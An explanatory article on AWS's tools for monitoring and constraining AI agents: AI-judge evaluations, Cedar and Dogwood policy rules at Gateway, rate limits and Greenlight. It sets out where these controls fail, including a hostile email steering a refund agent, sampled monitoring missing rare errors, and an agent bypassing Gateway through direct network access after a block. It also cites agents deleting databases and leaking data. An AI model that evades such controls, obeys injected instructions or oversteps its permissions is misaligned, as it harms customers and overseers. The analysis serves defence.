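AWS came closer to constant supervision with AgentCore Evaluations, which it announced in December 2025 and made generally available in March 2026. The service mostly uses a second AI model as a judge, which reads the conversation, the available tools and the agent's tool calls, writes an explanation and then gives a score. AWS's *Build reliable AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations* describes 13 built-in evaluators. Some grade a reply for qualities such as correctness or helpfulness, others check whether the agent chose the right tool and gave it the right inputs, and one assesses whether the user achieved their goals.

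Developers can run the evaluators before release and compare the agent's answers with known correct ones. Once the agent is live, the service scores a chosen percentage of its traffic. A company can set an alarm to go off when scores drop, for example if the politeness score falls by more than 10% over eight hours.

Live scoring can catch errors that the dashboards miss. In the support example, the evaluator for tool inputs might flag that the agent looked up customer 123 and then requested the orders of customer 132. Motorway, an online marketplace for used cars, worked with AWS on a system that combined pre-release tests with live monitoring. AWS's *Evaluating AI Agents* reports that the system reduced incorrect search results from one query in eight to one in 50 and cut the time to detect a problem from hours to minutes. The faster detection is the better evidence for live scoring, because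 the pre-release tests may account for much of the gain in accuracy.

Sampling makes rare mistakes easy to miss. If the service scores 5% of sessions at random, it has a 95% chance of skipping the one session in which the agent refunds the wrong person. Even if it scores that session, one low score would barely change the day's average.

AWS acknowledges that an AI judge cannot reliably confirm whether an exact figure, such as $8,333.33 on a pay stub, appears in a reply, and it recommends ordinary code for such checks. Code is also cheaper to run, so a company can more easily afford to check every session.

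Other errors come from outside the conversation. The "faithfulness" evaluator measures whether a reply agrees with the material the agent had. If the shop's product database wrongly listed a European adapter, a reply that repeated the mistake could score well. An AWS post reproduced by HKU SPACE, a college in Hong Kong, mentions customers complaining about an order change that the agent never made. A judge might detect the missing tool call, but comparing the reply with the order system would be more reliable.

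AWS recommends that people who know the business help design the measures, review some conversations themselves and adjust custom evaluators until the scores match their own judgement. For a support agent, an experienced member of staff could grade 50 conversations a week without seeing the evaluator's scores, then compare the two sets. This is far less work than reading every trace, and it would give the company some idea of how often the evaluator is wrong.

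## Governance through rules on what agents may do

When Amazon launched AgentCore in July 2025, it named governance, along with security and reliability, as a standard that businesses require of agents. But none of AgentCore's seven services was dedicated to enforcing rules on what agents do. Such rules could stop a wrong refund before it is paid, which traces and scores alone cannot do. In practice, governance meant permissions to use tools and records of how agents had used them.

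A permission determines whether an agent may use the refund tool at all. A rule can also limit how the agent uses it, for example by blocking refunds above $500 or on orders more than 90 days old. Developers could already write such limits into the tool's code, which works well for one tool. With fifty tools from ten teams, it becomes hard to list all the limits, let alone check that they are consistent.

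### Rules on single actions

AWS previewed Policy in AgentCore in December 2025 and released it fully the following March. Security and compliance staff can use it to set limits without changing the agent's code, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Policy checks each request on its way from the model to the tool:

1. The model proposes a $40 refund for the broken lamp.
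2. The agent's program sends the request to AgentCore Gateway, with a token that identifies the user.
3. The policy engine compares the request with the company's rules.
4. If the rules allow the refund, Gateway forwards the request to the payment system. If they don't, the payment system never receives it.

Companies write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language from AWS, or describe them in English for a model to translate. The engine allows a request only if at least one rule permits it and none forbids it. This control is deterministic, meaning that ordinary code outside the model enforces the rules and produces the same result for the same request.

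Cedar has no loops and no memory of earlier requests, so software can turn a set of rules into formulas and prove what they allow, a method called automated reasoning. A proof covers every refund amount, including $499.99, which tests of $50, $499 and $501 would miss. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes one rule that permits refunds under $100 for gold customers and another that forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Together they block every refund to a gold customer, and the analysis reports the conflict before the rules take effect.

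The analysis can also compare two versions of a rule. In another AWS example, an editor adds a condition to the exception in a discount rule. The new version allows a bulk discount on 73 units of a limited-edition product, which the old version did not allow. A human reviewer could easily miss this because the edit seems to make the rule stricter.

### Rules on content, sequences and speed

In June 2026, AWS connected Policy to Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters for prompt injection, harmful content and sensitive data. AWS's *New in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) explains that "detection can be probabilistic, but the policy enforcement is always deterministic". The policy engine will therefore let a malicious email through whenever the filter scores it as harmless.

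A rule on single actions also misses harm that builds up over several actions. An agent with a $500 limit per order could place ten orders of $400. According to Constellation Research's *AWS Summit 2026* (2026), AWS told analysts in June that it was working on rules that cover a whole session. In August it released Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar for this purpose. A Dogwood rule can require one step before another, or limit a running total. In an example from AWS's *Temporal policies*, an agent may sell shares only if an approval for the same stock and number of shares came within the previous hour.

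These rules are easier to get wrong. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a $5,000 cap on transfers and an agent that requests three $2,000 transfers at the same time. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when each request arrives, and all three go through. Changing one word so that the rule adds up requests makes the engine refuse the third. Cedar's analysis cannot check these rules, so companies have no such proofs for some of the hardest rules to write.

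Dogwood's history also covers only one session, and the calling software chooses the session's identifier. A shop that opened a new session for each complaint would have a $5,000 cap per complaint and no cap for the day.

Rate limits, which AWS released at the same time, restrict how fast each caller can send requests, use tokens or open connections. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026) describes an agent that retries a failing tool all night. The limits apply per second or per minute, so an agent held to ten requests a minute could still make 4,800 in eight hours. That is much better than no limit, but the company would also need an alarm or a budget to stop the loop. According to AWS's release notes, the limiter lets requests through if a temporary fault affects it, which is reasonable for controlling costs but would be a poor choice for preventing harm.

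### Greenlight

Someone has to write the rules for all these controls, and AWS Greenlight, which AWS previewed on 1 December 2026, helps write them. A team chooses source material, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls, and a language model drafts rules from it. Automated reasoning then checks for conflicts and for combinations of access that would let the agent reach something outside its approved limits. Before approving a rule, the team can see which past calls it would have blocked (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*). Greenlight sends the approved rules for enforcement to Gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents.

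| Control | Available from | What it examines | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy with Cedar rules | December 2025 (preview) | One tool call | At Gateway, before the tool |
| Guardrails in Policy | June 2026 | Content going to and from tools | At Gateway, before and after the tool |
| Dogwood rules | August 2026 | A tool call and the session's earlier calls | At Gateway, before the tool |
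| Rate limits | August 2026 | The speed of a caller's use | At Gateway, before the tool or model |
| Greenlight | December 2026 (preview) | The rules themselves | Before deployment, with enforcement at Gateway or in Strands Box |

In *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, Wheatley (2026) reports AWS's claim that a company needs to test each rule only once, because a proof holds in every situation. The proof shows which actions the rules allow, but it does not predict which of those actions the model will choose, so the company still has to test the agent.

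Rules drafted from past behaviour need particular care. If staff routinely refunded customers without checking the order, this would look like normal practice in the logs, and a model could draft a rule that permits it.

### Garman's arithmetic

Garman introduced Greenlight with a calculation. If an agent makes an error on 0.1% of its steps, he said, it has about a 35% chance of success over 1,000 steps, according to Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*. For an error rate *e* and *n* steps, the chance of no errors at all is (1 − *e*)^*n*:

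- At an error rate of 0.1%, it is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, slightly better than Garman's figure.
- At 0.01%, it is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%.

The calculation is a good warning about long tasks, but real agents don't quite fit its assumptions that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the whole task. An agent that searches for the wrong order number may notice and search again. If it corrected nine out of ten errors before they did harm, its effective error rate would fall from 0.1% to 0.01%, and its chance of success would rise from 37% to 90%. Errors also tend to cluster, because one confusing document can cause several. For the same average error rate, clustering leaves more tasks with no errors.

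Rules improve an agent's chance of completing a task only by catching errors that would break a rule. Suppose half of the agent's errors would, and the agent finds the right action each time Gateway blocks a wrong one. The error rate per step then halves to 0.05%, which gives a 61% chance of success over 1,000 steps. If the agent instead gives up when Gateway blocks an action, the task still fails, but harmlessly. Preventing harm may matter more to a bank than completing more tasks, but it does not make the agent more likely to complete all 1,000 steps.

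AWS has tended to blur this difference. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) quotes Preethi C N, the company's director of AgentCore, as saying that Greenlight provides "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent enforcement". Garman's figure is for how often an agent finishes its work correctly. Hers is for how often the system applies a rule, and an agent could obey every rule and still fail most of its tasks.

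The same difficulty affects an airline example from Shawn Bice, AWS's vice president of AI services. The airline makes 100,000 rebookings a day, and errors in 1% of them could leave 1,000 travellers stuck. According to *AWS executives* (Faye, 2026), Greenlight suggested a rule against stranding any passenger and proved that it holds. A rule about tool calls could stop an agent from cancelling one seat before it has booked another, but it can't get the passenger home if every later flight is full.

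### Trust from limits and trust from results

Sivasubramanian has offered two grounds for trusting agents. One comes from combining language models with automated reasoning, an approach that bases trust on what an agent cannot do. Byron Cook, an AWS scientist, gave a talk on this approach during Sivasubramanian's December 2025 keynote, according to the summary in *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

In his June 2026 keynote, while discussing Amazon Quick, Sivasubramanian said that more context leads to better outcomes and so to more trust, and that "when you trust it more, you end up handing them more things". He called this a virtuous cycle. AWS took a similar approach with a security agent it announced at the same summit. GeekWire reported that the agent starts in a supervised "learn mode" and earns the right to act alone.

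People extend trust to new colleagues in much the same way, which works for common mistakes but is less safe for rare ones. By Garman's arithmetic, an agent with a 0.1% error rate has a 90% chance of completing its first 100 steps without a mistake, so a company could easily give it more work before seeing an error. Limits are most valuable in this period, and a company would be wise to relax them more slowly than its confidence grows.

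### A permitted refund to the wrong customer

A $500 cap stops the agent from refunding $5,000 for a lamp, but not from refunding $40 to customer 132 when customer 123 sent the complaint, because the agent is allowed to pay refunds of that size.

A more specific rule can catch some of these errors. If the customer has signed in, a Cedar rule can require the customer number in the refund to match the one in the customer's token, which the model cannot alter. A complaint sent by email has no such token, but Dogwood offers a partial substitute. AWS's documentation includes a rule that permits a transfer only to an account the agent looked up within the previous hour. A shop could likewise allow refunds only to customers the agent had looked up in that session.

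This would stop the agent if it looked up customer 123 and then mistyped the number, but not if it looked up customer 132 in the first place, since the two numbers would match. A hostile email might also persuade the agent to look up the attacker's account and then pay it, which would satisfy the rule. Each additional rule prevents some errors, but a rule can compare only the facts available to the policy engine, and those may not include who deserves the refund.

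On its public-sector blog, AWS attributes most failures to agents that follow their instructions exactly in circumstances nobody expected. For example, an agent that works well when it writes to 50 lapsed donors may misbehave when someone runs it on the full membership database. AWS recommends Policy for such problems. A limit of 100 recipients would help, but only if someone thought to set it before the agent ran on the full database.

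### Errors in translation

Rules can also fail to match what their writers meant. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states that refunds must be "$500 or less" but then presents a rule that allows only amounts below $500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. The mistake is small and makes the rule stricter than intended, but it appears in the documentation that customers use to learn Cedar.

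Automated reasoning alone would probably not flag this rule, because the rule contains no contradiction. The analysis can detect a rule that allows everything, allows nothing or conflicts with another, but it has no independent information about what the company wanted. A person who reads the rule closely, or tests it with a $500 refund, is more likely to find the error.

Garman therefore went too far when he said that mathematical logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation". Logic can prove what a rule allows once the rule is in formal language, but the rule can be misinterpreted when it is translated into that language. For a related service that checks a model's answers, AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* reports accuracy of up to 99% when the translation into logic is unambiguous, but company policies are often ambiguous. A policy that allows refunds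 for "damaged goods" leaves open whether a scratched box counts, and somebody has to decide that before a computer can enforce the policy.

### Rules that do not depend on the model

The best argument for these controls is that they work even when the model behaves badly. AWS advises companies to treat the model as an "untrusted actor" because a malicious email can override its instructions and it can be confidently wrong. For example, a refund cap at Gateway still applies in both cases.

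Agents can also do serious harm without an attacker. Wheatley mentions dozens of accounts of agents that leaked customer data, took important databases offline, or even deleted them while trying to complete a task. A rule at Gateway can block a deletion regardless of why the model requested it.

These rules work only if the agent cannot bypass Gateway, because Policy checks only the traffic that passes through it. If an agent also has open internet access and a password for the payment system, it can issue a refund directly, and the cap won't apply. The agent may try this if Gateway blocks a refund it needs to finish its task. Greenlight blocks network destinations by default, which should close many such paths. Companies that use Policy without Greenlight need to restrict network access themselves.

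The main alternative to rules is human approval. AWS argues that relying on it for every important step sacrifices the agent's autonomy and tires the people who approve. Both objections are fair, but a person can catch a refund that is within the cap but makes no sense. For expensive or irreversible actions, companies should probably keep both rules and human approval.

### Who answers for a harm that the rules allowed

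Under Greenlight, a model drafts the rules, AWS's software checks and enforces them, and the customer's staff approve them. If Gateway let through a refund that a rule clearly forbade, the shop would have a good complaint against AWS. If the rules allowed the refund, the shop is the natural party to hold responsible, since it chose the limits and deployed the agent. The shop still owes $40 to the customer with the broken lamp, because that customer dealt with the shop.

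Responsibility is harder to assign when the shop approved a faulty rule that Greenlight had drafted. The shop should bear some responsibility for approving it, but how much depends on whether the reviewer could realistically have found the fault. LoanLogics, which sells mortgage-auditing technology and plans to use Greenlight, wants its agents to follow thousands of policies from government agencies, investors and banks. At two minutes each, 3,000 rules would take 100 hours to review. Reviewers may start approving rules as automatically as they once approved actions, and a faulty rule approved carelessly affects every later case it covers.

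Consulting firms may also write some of the rules. According to Millward, Garman told AWS's partners that customers "need your help" to put these tools into use, and the research firm IDC sees an opportunity for these partners to build custom sets of rules for regulated industries. A small lender that bought such a set might understand it less well than the firm that wrote it. The lender would still have to explain a wrongly refused loan to the applicant, so its contract with the firm should state who corrects the rules when the law changes and who pays if they are wrong.

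A company can use Policy's logs to help establish which rule allowed an action. If it also records who approved each rule and why, it can find the person best placed to explain and correct the decision. Where no rule addressed the danger, as with the agent that wrote to the whole membership, there is no approval to trace. The manager who decided the agent was ready to run unsupervised should then answer for the harm.
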